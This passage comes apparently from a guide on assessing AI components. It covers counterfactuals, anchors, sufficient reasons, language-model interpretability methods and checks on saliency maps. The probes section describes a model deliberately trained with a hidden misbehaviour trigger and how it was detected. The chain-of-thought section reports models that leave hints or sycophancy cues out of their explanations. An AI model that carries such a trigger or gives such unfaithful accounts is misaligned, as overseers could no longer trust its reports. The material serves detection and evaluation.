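A *counterfactual* is a changed input, close to the original, that receives a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, find one by solving

min over x′, max over λ: λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ the changed one, y′ the output the assessor wants, and d a measure of distance. The first term penalises outputs that differ from y′, and the second penalises moving x′ away from x. The software solves for x′ with a small λ, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′.

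For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the cases from the median of feature k. A change therefore counts for less in a feature that varies widely. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the result easier to tell someone.

In the loan example, each feature is 0 for half of the applicants and 1 for the other half, so its median and its MAD are both ½, and changing one feature adds 2 to the total that the search minimises. With a target score of 0.6, leaving the application unchanged misses the target by 0.2 and adds 0.04λ. Removing the debt or lengthening the employment adds 2 and hits the target exactly, so either change gives a lower total than no change once λ exceeds 50. If the target were the lender's cut-off of 0.5, the search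 would always leave the application unchanged, because 0.4 and 0.6 miss the target by the same amount. The assessor can avoid this by penalising only scores below the target.

The suggested distance is also undefined for most yes-or-no features. If 60% of applicants had low debt, the median and the MAD for debt would both be 0, and the formula would divide by zero. Such features need a different scale, and the choice of scale affects which counterfactual is closest.

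Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactuals with a gradient-based optimiser of the kind used to train neural networks, which requires access to the model's internals. An assessor without that access can search by trial and error, which takes more queries. Either way, once the search finds a counterfactual, the assessor can confirm it with a single query. A failed search is only weak evidence that no counterfactual exists, because a better search might find one.

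### Possible and actionable changes

The objective does not require x′ to describe a possible applicant. If the search treats high income as an ordinary number, the smallest change that reaches a score of 0.5 is to raise I from 1 to 1⅓, which is a meaningless value for I.

Wachter and colleagues ran into the same problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, entrance exam score and race. The data coded race as 0 for white and 1 for black. They searched for small changes that would give each student an average prediction, at first measuring the size of a change by plain squared distance. The search gave one student a race of 0.3 and another a race of −1.0. When they allowed only 0 or 1, it gave the second student a grade-point average of 8.4, about twice the usual US maximum. Squared distance treats a grade point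 and an exam point as equally large changes, although grades have a much narrower range. After they adjusted for each feature's spread, the second student's proposed grade-point average was 2.9.

For images, the same kind of search produces *adversarial examples*, which are pictures altered so slightly that people can barely see the change, but which receive a different label. Wachter and colleagues suggest that these pictures lie slightly outside the space of real images. They conclude that a counterfactual must come from a world that is possible as well as nearby, and that nobody yet knew how to guarantee this for photographs.

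Later work adds constraints to the search. According to BigInsight (2021), a Norwegian research centre, the counterfactual should change few features, resemble real cases, be consistent with causal links and include only changes that the person could make. For example, a lender could exclude any change that lowers an applicant's age. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) describes a method that aims to make counterfactuals plausible and actionable by training the model itself, so only a developer can use it.

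Keeping features such as race fixed makes sense when counterfactuals serve as advice, but it can hide discrimination from an assessor. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which showed that the network used race. A search that kept race fixed could not have revealed this. An assessor checking for discrimination should therefore let such features vary, even though nobody would pass the result on as advice. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

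### Choice, retraining and the world outside the model

The refused applicant has two counterfactuals at the same distance, and an applicant with thirty features may have hundreds, so the lender has to choose which to report. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals, which their method can find by starting the search from different random points. This helps, but someone still has to choose the distance measure and the number of counterfactuals to show.

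A counterfactual can also become invalid when the model changes. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) requires *recourse*, or advice on how to get a better decision, to remain valid after such changes. Suppose the refused applicant stays in the job until their employment counts as long, but by then the lender has raised its cut-off to 0.65. The applicant scores 0.6, as predicted, and the lender refuses again. Retraining can have the same effect. *ElliCE* (2026) points out that a counterfactual that is valid for one model can fail for another that fits the data almost equally well.

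*ElliCE* therefore searches for changes that work across an approximation of the whole set of well-fitting models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) surveys related methods, including one for random forests that treats a change's validity after retraining as probabilistic. A safer change usually requires more of the applicant. To meet a cut-off of 0.65, the refused applicant would have to clear the debt and also stay in the job, which gives a score of 0.8. A lender could instead promise to honour its original advice for a fixed period. In either case, the counterfactual still explains the first refusal, since that decision came from the old model and cut-off.

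The last objection is that editing a row of data differs from changing a person's circumstances. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job to clear a debt also resets their length of employment, but the search changed debt and held employment fixed. Even a change that works may improve only the score, like the higher credit limits in Lipton's example. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) cites research on "improvement-focused" recourse, which aims at changes that improve the underlying outcome. Finding such changes requires a causal model of borrowers, which the component doesn't contain. The objection is serious for anyone who gives advice, but an assessor who only wants to know how the score depends on its inputs can ignore it.

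### Anchors

An *anchor* is a rule under which an output almost always stays the same, whereas a counterfactual shows how the output could change. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) judge a rule by its precision and coverage. *Precision* is the share of altered inputs satisfying the rule that get the same output as the original case. *Coverage* is the share of all altered inputs that satisfy the rule. An anchor must apply to the original case and have a precision of at least τ, which the researchers set at 95%. The method searches for the qualifying rule with the greatest coverage.

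For the loan refusal, with all eight kinds of applicant as the altered inputs, the possible rules are these:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 62.5% | 100% |
| High income | 25% | 50% |
| High debt | 75% | 50% |
| Short employment | 75% | 50% |
| High income and high debt | 50% | 25% |
| High income and short employment | 50% | 25% |
| High debt and short employment | 100% | 25% |
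| All three | 100% | 12.5% |

At τ = 95%, the anchor is "high debt and short employment". At τ = 75%, either condition alone would qualify, so a report of an anchor should include its threshold.

With more features, the software builds rules by adding one condition at a time and keeps the ten most promising rules at each stage. It estimates their precision from samples and draws more samples for rules that are hard to tell apart. The final rule may fail for up to 5% of altered inputs, and there is a chance, which the researchers also set at 5%, that the sampling has overestimated its precision.

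Ribeiro and colleagues applied the method to 400 boosted trees that predicted whether loans on the Lending Club website would go bad. One anchor was a FICO credit score of 649 or less. For a system that answered questions about a photograph, the anchor for the answer "dog" was the word "What". The system also answered "dog" when asked what toenail was paired in the flowchart.

An anchor states which cases it covers, so it is harder to over-apply than a list of LIME coefficients. Across three datasets and three types of model, anchors correctly predicted the output for 93% to almost 100% of the new cases they covered. LIME's linear models, applied to every new case, were right for 66% to 81%. But the average anchor covered only 1% to 29% of cases. In a user study, 26 students predicted an income model's outputs after seeing one explanation. With an anchor, they attempted 43% of the cases and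 got all of them right; with LIME, they attempted 89% and got 68% of those right. This advantage in accuracy did not appear on data about re-offending, where both groups were right about 98% of the time after one explanation.

Anchors are least useful for borderline cases, where almost any change can flip the output. For one person whose predicted probability of earning over $50,000 was 57%, the anchor needed nine conditions. The Alan Turing Institute adds that the method requires cutting numerical features into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds. A precision of 95% depends on how the software generates altered inputs, and the true rate may differ for a lender's real applicants.

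### Sufficient reasons and how a solver proves them

A *sufficient reason* removes the uncertainty of sampling. It is a set S of feature values that guarantees the decision:

for every input x′ that agrees with x on all features in S, decision(x′) = decision(x)

The set is *minimal* if removing any feature from it would break the guarantee. A case can have several minimal reasons of different sizes, and finding the smallest is harder than finding an arbitrary one.

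For the loan refusal, high debt together with short employment is the only minimal sufficient reason. To find it, a solver starts with all three features fixed and frees them one at a time:

1. Free income. Both applicants with high debt and short employment get a refusal, so income stays free.
2. Free debt as well. The applicant with high income, low debt and short employment gets a loan, so debt must be fixed again.
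3. Free employment instead. The applicant with high income, high debt and long employment gets a loan, so employment must be fixed again.

A large model has too many possible inputs for the solver to list, so the solver translates the model into logical or arithmetic constraints and searches for an input that breaks the guarantee. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the guarantee. This requires the model's full structure and weights, so an assessor with only closed-box access can't use it. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a weaker version that checks only a sample of inputs, such as the training data. It is fast and needs only the model's outputs, but its guarantee covers only the sampled inputs.

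Sufficient reasons are closely related to counterfactuals. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) defines a *contrastive explanation* as a minimal set of features that can flip the decision if they change. The refused applicant has two, debt alone and employment alone. Every minimal sufficient reason contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, because otherwise changing features outside the reason could flip the decision. Someone who knows all the contrastive explanations can therefore work out all the minimal sufficient reasons, and vice versa.

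A proof that covers every input also covers impossible ones. The earlier version of the loan formula has 0.5·I − 0.2·T in place of 0.3·I, where T is the higher tax rate. Under that formula, an applicant with high income, high debt, short employment and the lower tax rate would score 0.6. This combination is impossible, but the guarantee must still cover it, so the minimal reason for refusal now includes paying the higher tax rate. The proof is correct about the formula, but the added feature makes no difference to any applicant in the data.

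### The cost of a proof

For decision trees and several other simple families, algorithms can find a minimal reason in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Finding one is much harder for random forests and neural networks. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, note that a single check on a neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They also note that the one-at-a-time procedure needs a check for every feature.

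One method reduces computing time by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network produces a range for each output, wide enough to include what the original would produce. If these ranges guarantee the label, the original network will produce that label too. If they don't, the software splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the check. This cut computing time by 36% to 56% on three sets of small images. With a limit of 100 seconds per image of a handwritten digit, explanations still contained an average of 204 of the 784 pixels, compared with 409 for the standard procedure.

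In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) free many pixels at once by calculating a limit on their combined effect. For a convolutional network on the same type of digits, their method took 5.6 seconds and left 122 pixels, while VERIX+, the leading earlier method, took 57 seconds and left 160. The 122 pixels are sufficient but may not be minimal. A further search to guarantee a minimal set left 114 pixels and brought the total time to 34 seconds. For one network that classified traffic signs, however, the method left more pixels than VERIX+. They also report what they believe are the first formal explanations for a residual network on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Exact methods are too slow for this type of network.

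These guarantees are much narrower than the one for the loan decision. In the digit experiments, each free pixel could change by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Keeping the 122 pixels fixed therefore guarantees that the label stays the same if faint noise is added to the other pixels, but not if someone replaces them. A list of 122 pixels is also far too long for a person to take in as a reason.

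### The conflict with Shapley values

High income had the largest attribution when the earlier Shapley calculation compared the refused applicant with all applicants, but it is not part of the sufficient reason for the refusal. Employment is part of that reason, although its attribution was zero when the reference was (0,0,0).

Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature *irrelevant* to a decision if it appears in none of the minimal sufficient reasons. In their example, a decision tree with four yes-or-no features, the only irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value, 0.17, and the other three each have −0.12. They then examined every non-constant function of four such features. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. They conclude that Shapley values are "fundamentally flawed" as explanations. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*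 (2023) extends the result to functions with any number of yes-or-no features.

The 62% figure makes the problem look more common than it is, because it counts a function if even one of its 16 inputs shows the problem. By the study's totals, the wrong order occurs for about 10% of inputs, and an irrelevant feature comes first for fewer than 0.2%. Most of these functions are also arbitrary tables that training is unlikely to produce, so none of the percentages estimates how often the problem affects real components.

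Part of the conflict in the loan example arises because the attributions divided the score, while the sufficient reason concerned the decision. A score of exactly 0.4 is guaranteed only if all three features, including income, stay fixed. If the Shapley calculation instead uses the decision, with 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal, income gets +0.21 and debt and employment get −0.29 each. Income's value is now the smallest in magnitude, but it is not zero. Knowing only that someone has a high income doubles their chance of a loan from 3/8 to 3/4, and Shapley values include that effect even when the other two features already settle the decision.

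Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but replace the value function with one that assigns 1 to a set of features if it is sufficient for the decision and 0 if it isn't. For the refusal, income gets 0, and debt and employment get ½ each. *The Explanation Game* (2025) likewise attributes the conflict solely to the value function. The corrected values agree with the sufficient reasons, but they are never negative and don't show how much a feature changes the score.

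In experiments with several types of model, Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features under the old and new values and reported essentially no correlation, but their figures are more mixed. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the average agreement was 0.84 on a small iris flower dataset, around 0.4 on spam e-mails and 0 on handwritten digits. The new values were computed from samples rather than proofs, so these differences don't measure how far SHAP departs from exact sufficient reasons.

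## Language models: tests on internal activations and on the model's own explanations

Suppose the lender replaces the loan formula with a language model that takes each applicant's letter and generates a reply. The software splits the letter into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A 200-token reply therefore consists of 200 outputs, each of which depends on the letter and all the tokens generated before it.

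The earlier tests are poorly suited to this process. Partial dependence and permutation importance need features that mean the same thing in every case, but the fifth word of a letter has no fixed meaning across letters. Attribution methods divide a single number among the inputs, so the assessor has to pick one, such as the probability of "refused" at a certain position. If the reply has already begun with "Unfortunately", the attribution may go mostly to that word rather than to anything in the letter. Deleting words at random also produces off-distribution inputs.

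Scores for single tokens also can't show that two tokens matter together. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the example of a system that checks a claim against evidence, where the name "Rodney" matters because it occurs in both texts. The product of income and employment in the loan formula causes the same difficulty. Some methods score pairs of tokens instead, but a letter of 1,000 tokens has almost 500,000 pairs.

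An assessor who has the model's weights can look at its *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Most language models are *transformers*, which are stacks of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream*, and every layer adds to it. Within a layer, *attention heads* copy information from one token's position to another, and *MLP blocks* transform the numbers at each position separately.

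### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that tests whether activations contain a particular piece of information. To find out whether they contain an applicant's level of debt, the assessor takes these steps:

1. Collect letters from applicants whose debts are on record.
2. Run the model on each letter and save the activations from one layer.
3. Train a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to predict high debt from the activations.
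4. Measure its accuracy on new letters.

High probe accuracy shows that the activations correlate with debt, but not that later layers use the information, so a probe alone doesn't explain the model's behaviour. Low accuracy is also inconclusive, because the classifier may be too simple to extract information that the activations contain.

A complex probe can succeed by fitting accidental patterns. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, recommend training the same kind of probe on random labels and reporting the difference:

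selectivity = accuracy on the real property − accuracy on random labels

If a probe scores 90% on debt and 85% on random labels, the 90% says little about the activations.

Correlation is enough when the assessor only wants to detect a behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when its prompt contained a trigger, such as the year 2024. Other researchers built a linear detector from general prompts about whether the model was doing something dangerous, paired with the answers "yes" and "no". It separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%, which means that a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. They attributed this to how strongly the trigger changed the activations. Behaviour that nobody deliberately trained into a model may change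 the activations less, which would make it harder to detect.

### Activation patching

*Activation patching* tests for cause by copying an activation from one run of the model into another:

1. Run the model on an input and record the output.
2. Run it on a second input that differs in one respect, and save the activations.
3. Run it on the first input again, but replace one activation with the saved value from the second.
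4. Calculate the effect, which is the output from step 1 minus the output from step 3.

The loan formula shows how patching results can differ from a probe's. Suppose the software calculates two intermediate values, 0.3·I − 0.2·D and I·E, and also stores a copy of E that no later step uses. The assessor starts with the refused applicant, who scores 0.4, and patches in values from a run in which the same applicant has long employment and scores 0.6.

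| Intermediate value | Best accuracy of a probe for long employment | Score after patching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3·I − 0.2·D | 50% | 0.4 |
| I·E | 75% | 0.6 |
| Unused copy of E | 100% | 0.4 |

The probe works best on the copy that has no effect. Patching correctly identifies I·E as the value through which employment changes the score.

An assessor can also turn a probe into a causal test by deleting the information that it found. If h is the activation and w the direction along which a linear probe separates the two classes, *amnesic probing* replaces h with

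h − (h·w / |w|²) w

and measures the change in the output. If nothing changes, the model may still use the information, because it may hold another copy elsewhere. Patching can fail in the same way. If a network calculated I·E twice and used the larger result, setting one copy to 0 would have no effect.

Large models have too many components to patch one by one. A faster method, *edge attribution patching*, estimates the effect of every connection by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two activations. It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. For I·E, the gradient is 0.2 and the difference is 1, so the estimated change is 0.2, which is correct. Like other gradient methods, it can be wrong when the output doesn't change in proportion to the activation.

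Researchers use such results to assemble a *circuit*, a set of components that together produce a behaviour. They then test whether the behaviour disappears when they remove the circuit, and whether it persists when they replace all other activations with those from a different input. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. They cite no study for this range, so it is best treated as a rule of thumb. The unexplained variance may come from backup pathways or from components that handle unusual cases. Patching also creates combinations of activations that may never occur in ordinary use, so it shares the off-distribution problem of tests that shuffle inputs.

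### Sparse autoencoders

Patching can show that a component matters without showing what its activations mean. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is *superposition*: the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations, and only a few concepts are active at once. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), which Elhadri and colleagues used to make a network for tables more readable, tries to recover these directions. It rewrites an activation x as

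x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where the d's are learned directions, or features, and the z's are their strengths, almost all of which are zero. In the standard version, training minimises

(squared error of the reconstruction) + λ × (sum of the strengths)

For Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, an SAE might turn 2,304 numbers into 73,728 possible features. That is too many to describe by hand, so a second language model describes each feature based on the texts that activate it most. An automatic score then measures how well the description predicts where the feature is active.

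The description is evidence of correlation. To show that a feature affects the output, the assessor has to remove or strengthen it and run the model again. The reconstruction is also imperfect, and researchers often measure what it preserves by the *loss recovered*. A language model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token:

loss recovered = (loss with activations zeroed − loss with reconstructions) / (loss with activations zeroed − original loss)

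Suppose the loss is 2.0 with the original activations, 10.0 when they are set to zero, and 2.4 when they are replaced with reconstructions. The loss recovered is 95%, but the remaining rise of 0.4 means that the correct next token typically gets about a third less probability than with the original activations.

Results from 2025 and 2026 cast doubt on whether SAEs find the concepts that a model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 known directions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were much more common than others, as in real text. All four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the best recovered 43%, almost all of them among the most common. The directions were random, which real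 concepts may not be, so the percentages may not carry over to language models. Still, the test shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well from mostly wrong features, and that rare concepts are the most likely to be missing.

On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with baselines in which random starting values fixed or restricted part of the SAE.

| Measure | Trained SAE | Baseline |
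|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a known concept in a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of these baselines could learn a great deal, even though its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A direction within that limit can still have a similarity of about 0.6 with a meaningful concept, compared with around 0.02 for two unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions. This was the baseline that matched the trained SAEs on interpretability. The comparison is still a serious problem for the scores, because they barely differ between features that were free to move and features that had to stay near a random start.

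In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, features from the random copies received interpretability scores similar to those from the trained models. This is probably because many features each responded to a single token. Such features are easy to describe, and information about the token can survive a pass through random layers. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but the usual scores don't measure this. An assessor should therefore ask for results on a randomised copy of the model before relying on a high score.

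Features also depend on the training run. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half stay the same when researchers retrain an SAE with a different random seed. A feature can also miss cases it appears to cover. For example, a feature for words starting with S may stay inactive on "short" because a more specific feature activates instead. The survey suggests using probes or other supervised methods when the assessor already knows which concept to look for. For the lender's model, a probe trained on labelled letters would test for debt more directly than a search through 73,728 features.

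### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* traces how a model produced one particular token. Its nodes are mostly features like those of an SAE, and its arrows show how strongly one feature influences another. Circuit Tracer, a method from 2025, builds the graph in five steps:

1. Train *transcoders*, which are similar to SAEs but imitate what the MLP blocks do, and substitute them for the blocks.
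2. Run this replacement model on the prompt and record which features are active at each token.
3. Hold the attention patterns fixed, so that the direct effect of one feature on another is linear.
4. Multiply each feature's strength by its effect per unit on every later feature.
5. Remove weak nodes and arrows until a person can follow the graph.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the graph might lead from features for spinning and webs to one for spiders, and then to the answer "8".

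The arrows describe direct influence within the replacement model. They are hypotheses about the original model, which an assessor can test by suppressing the spider feature in that model and checking whether the answer changes. The graph leaves some of the computation unexplained because the transcoders only approximate the MLP blocks. It also doesn't show why the model copied information from one word and not another, because the attention patterns are fixed. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) points out this gap, and adds that the method's general connections between features are so noisy that researchers need a separate graph for each prompt. An earlier approach based on SAE features needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of arrows to explain a behaviour.

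### Reading activations as words

Some methods translate an activation directly into words. The *logit lens* treats an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last one and calculates the probability of each token. This works only if both layers represent concepts in the same way. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that the method is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

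The *Jacobian lens* corrects for differences between layers. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it in July and tested it on Anthropic's Claude models. For each layer, they calculate

J = average of ∂(activation in the last layer) / ∂(activation in this layer)

over 1,000 prompts, including the effects on later tokens. They multiply an activation by J and convert the result into token scores. The highest-scoring words are those that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later in the text.

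For the prompt about spinning webs, the lens showed "spider", although the word occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. This is causal evidence that the direction affects the answer, but such swaps did not always work. On 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, they produced the expected new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

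The part of an activation that the lens can express in a few words accounted for at most 10% of the activation's variance, but it had a disproportionate effect on reasoning. In a test with 90 prompts, swapping only that part changed the answer as expected 61% of the time. Swapping the rest of the activation did so 28% of the time, and 6% of the time when the researchers held the part the lens can express fixed.

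Other tasks did not depend on this part. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with short lines, it broke them at about the right length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the prompt asked for the number of characters, numbers appeared and the same replacement changed the answer. Anthropic says that most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, does not involve this part of its activations. A loan decision may therefore depend on debt even if "debt" is absent from the readout for the loan letter. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

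The Jacobian lens's improvement over the logit lens can be small. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used both lenses on another model, Minerva-7B, to look for words that were detectable inside the model but suppressed in its output. In the later middle layers, the Jacobian lens found such words for 25 prompts and the logit lens for 21.

Researchers can also train a second language model to answer questions about the first model's activations, such as what goal they represent. Barez and colleagues warn that the second model may work out the original prompt from the activations and guess the answer from the prompt. Its answer can then be correct without describing anything the first model computed.

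### The model's own account

An assessor can also ask a language model to explain its answers. The model may give a reason after the answer or write a *chain of thought*, which is step-by-step text that comes before the answer. A reason given afterwards can't have affected the answer. In the ISO/IEC terms introduced earlier, such a reason is a justification unless someone shows that it matches the basis of the decision.

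A chain of thought can affect the answer, because the model's earlier tokens are part of the input for later ones. But models can carry out several steps without writing them down. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the expression "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it answered 49 straight away. The Jacobian lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. So the steps in a chain of thought need not be the ones that determined the answer.

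Researchers test this by inserting a hint:

1. Ask the model a question and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to the one in the hint.
4. Count how often the model's account mentions the hint.

In the loan example, the assessor could add a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the decision changes from approval to refusal and the model's explanation mentions only high debt, the explanation has left out a cause of the decision. Some answers vary between runs even without such a note, so the assessor should run the test several times both with and without it.

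*Lie to Me* (2026) applied a test of this kind to reasoning models, which generate long chains of thought before they answer. A judge using a Claude Sonnet model rated 69.7% of the models' accounts faithful, while a second method, which combined text patterns with another language model, rated 82.6% faithful. The two methods differed most on sycophancy hints, which suggest that the user favours a certain answer, and where the Sonnet judge's figure was 43 points lower. Both methods ranked the models in much the same order, so the test is more useful for comparing models than for measuring how often any one of them is faithful.

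The same study reported an exploratory finding that models often mentioned a hint in their chain of thought but left it out of the final answer. This matters to an applicant who receives only the final answer. *Lie to Me* cites earlier work in which biased prompts distorted models' chains of thought and the models did not acknowledge it, and later work that found the same failure in reasoning models.

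A high score on the hint test covers only the kinds of influence that the tester inserted. A model's explanations might mention a manager's note every time but never mention that applicants from one district get worse decisions. Mentioning the hint also doesn't show that the other reasons in the explanation are true. If the explanation gives high debt as the reason for a refusal, the assessor can check this by changing the debt in the letter and running the model again.

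### Language models built to be readable

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the model itself easier to understand by training *weight-sparse* transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible completions each, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text in code with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a set level of performance when every other part of the model was frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or *dense*, models that predicted code equally well. Removing the circuits severely damaged performance,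 so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening mark, and another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. An attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines whether the closing mark is double or single.

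Another circuit determines how many brackets are needed to close a list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. This explanation implies the model should fail on long lists, because extra text dilutes the average. The researchers confirmed the failure in the full model, and dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. Correctly predicting a new error is better evidence that an explanation is faithful than only fitting cases the researchers have already seen.

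Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. They struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. Making a model sparser made it worse at predicting code, but a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights was better at the task and easier to read.

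Even in these models, people have explained only a small part of the behaviour. The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple and examined them by hand, which took about a day each. Their account of the bracket circuit leaves out 59 neurons and channels. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

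Making only part of a language model readable can take less compute. Barez and colleagues describe a method that retrains an existing model so that each attention head draws on only a few tokens, with performance close to the original's. This makes it easier to see where information comes from, but the MLP blocks remain as hard to read as before.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to transfer the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar change on a second task had a weaker effect. The dense model in both experiments had only four layers, so it is unclear whether bridges could be used to explain a model large enough to assess loan letters.

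## Checking that an explanation is true of the component

An assessor can check an explanation of the loan score against the formula, but has nothing similar for checking a heat map from a network that classifies X-rays. Researchers have therefore developed indirect checks. Most change the component or its input, then test whether the explanation or the output responds as it should if the explanation is true.

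### Randomizing the weights or the labels

If an explanation describes a particular network, it should change when the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two checks. The weight check has four steps:

1. Compute a saliency map for a picture with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
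3. Continue layer by layer towards the input until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original, for example by the rank correlation of the pixels' values.

In the label check, researchers shuffle the labels of the training pictures, train a new network on the mislabelled pictures, and compare its maps with those of the original network. Large networks can memorise random labels, and those in the study reached over 95% accuracy on the training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. If a map looks the same for both networks, it can't explain how the original network connects pictures with their correct labels.

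The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both checks, but *guided backpropagation* and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. The maps from the two failing methods barely changed even when every weight was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data. A viewer could easily take the clean outline of a bird as evidence that the network had recognised the bird.

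For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how the researchers measured similarity between maps. After they randomised several blocks of layers, the bird was still visible in the map, and the rank correlation of the absolute values was still high. When they kept the signs, the correlation dropped to about zero almost immediately. Both methods assign zero to black pixels whatever the weights are (for integrated gradients, if the reference is black), so the map keeps some of the picture's shape.

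Later work showed that passing the check is weak evidence. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) found that uninformative maps with uncorrelated pixel values score well. For example, a map of fresh random noise would differ from the original every time. Failing is also less conclusive than it first seemed. Randomizing from the top leaves large activations in the lower layers, which will probably still contribute strongly to the output, so even a faithful map should change only partly. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data, and that guided backpropagation passes on tasks designed to control for this. The paper agrees that a map must depend on the model but suggests that this requirement may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. According to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with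 image and text classification* (2021), how the tester randomizes the weights also matters.

Developers can also design an explanation method to pass the randomization test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies two existing methods so that the outline of the input disappears when the weights are random. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between its maps before and after the weights are randomized, and concludes that the maps show "indeed what the model sees". This conclusion is too strong, because low similarity shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

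The weight check requires access to the model's internals, and the label check also requires the training data. If the component is sealed, its owner has to run both checks. The idea also applies beyond pictures. Heap and colleagues used it to compare sparse autoencoders on trained and random language models.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Another group of checks changes the input and leaves the component alone. Suppose an explanation names a set R of important features, or gives attributions from which the assessor takes the highest few. Let s be the component's score for the output being explained. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures in 2020 for text classifiers, which Shanklin and colleagues write as

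comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

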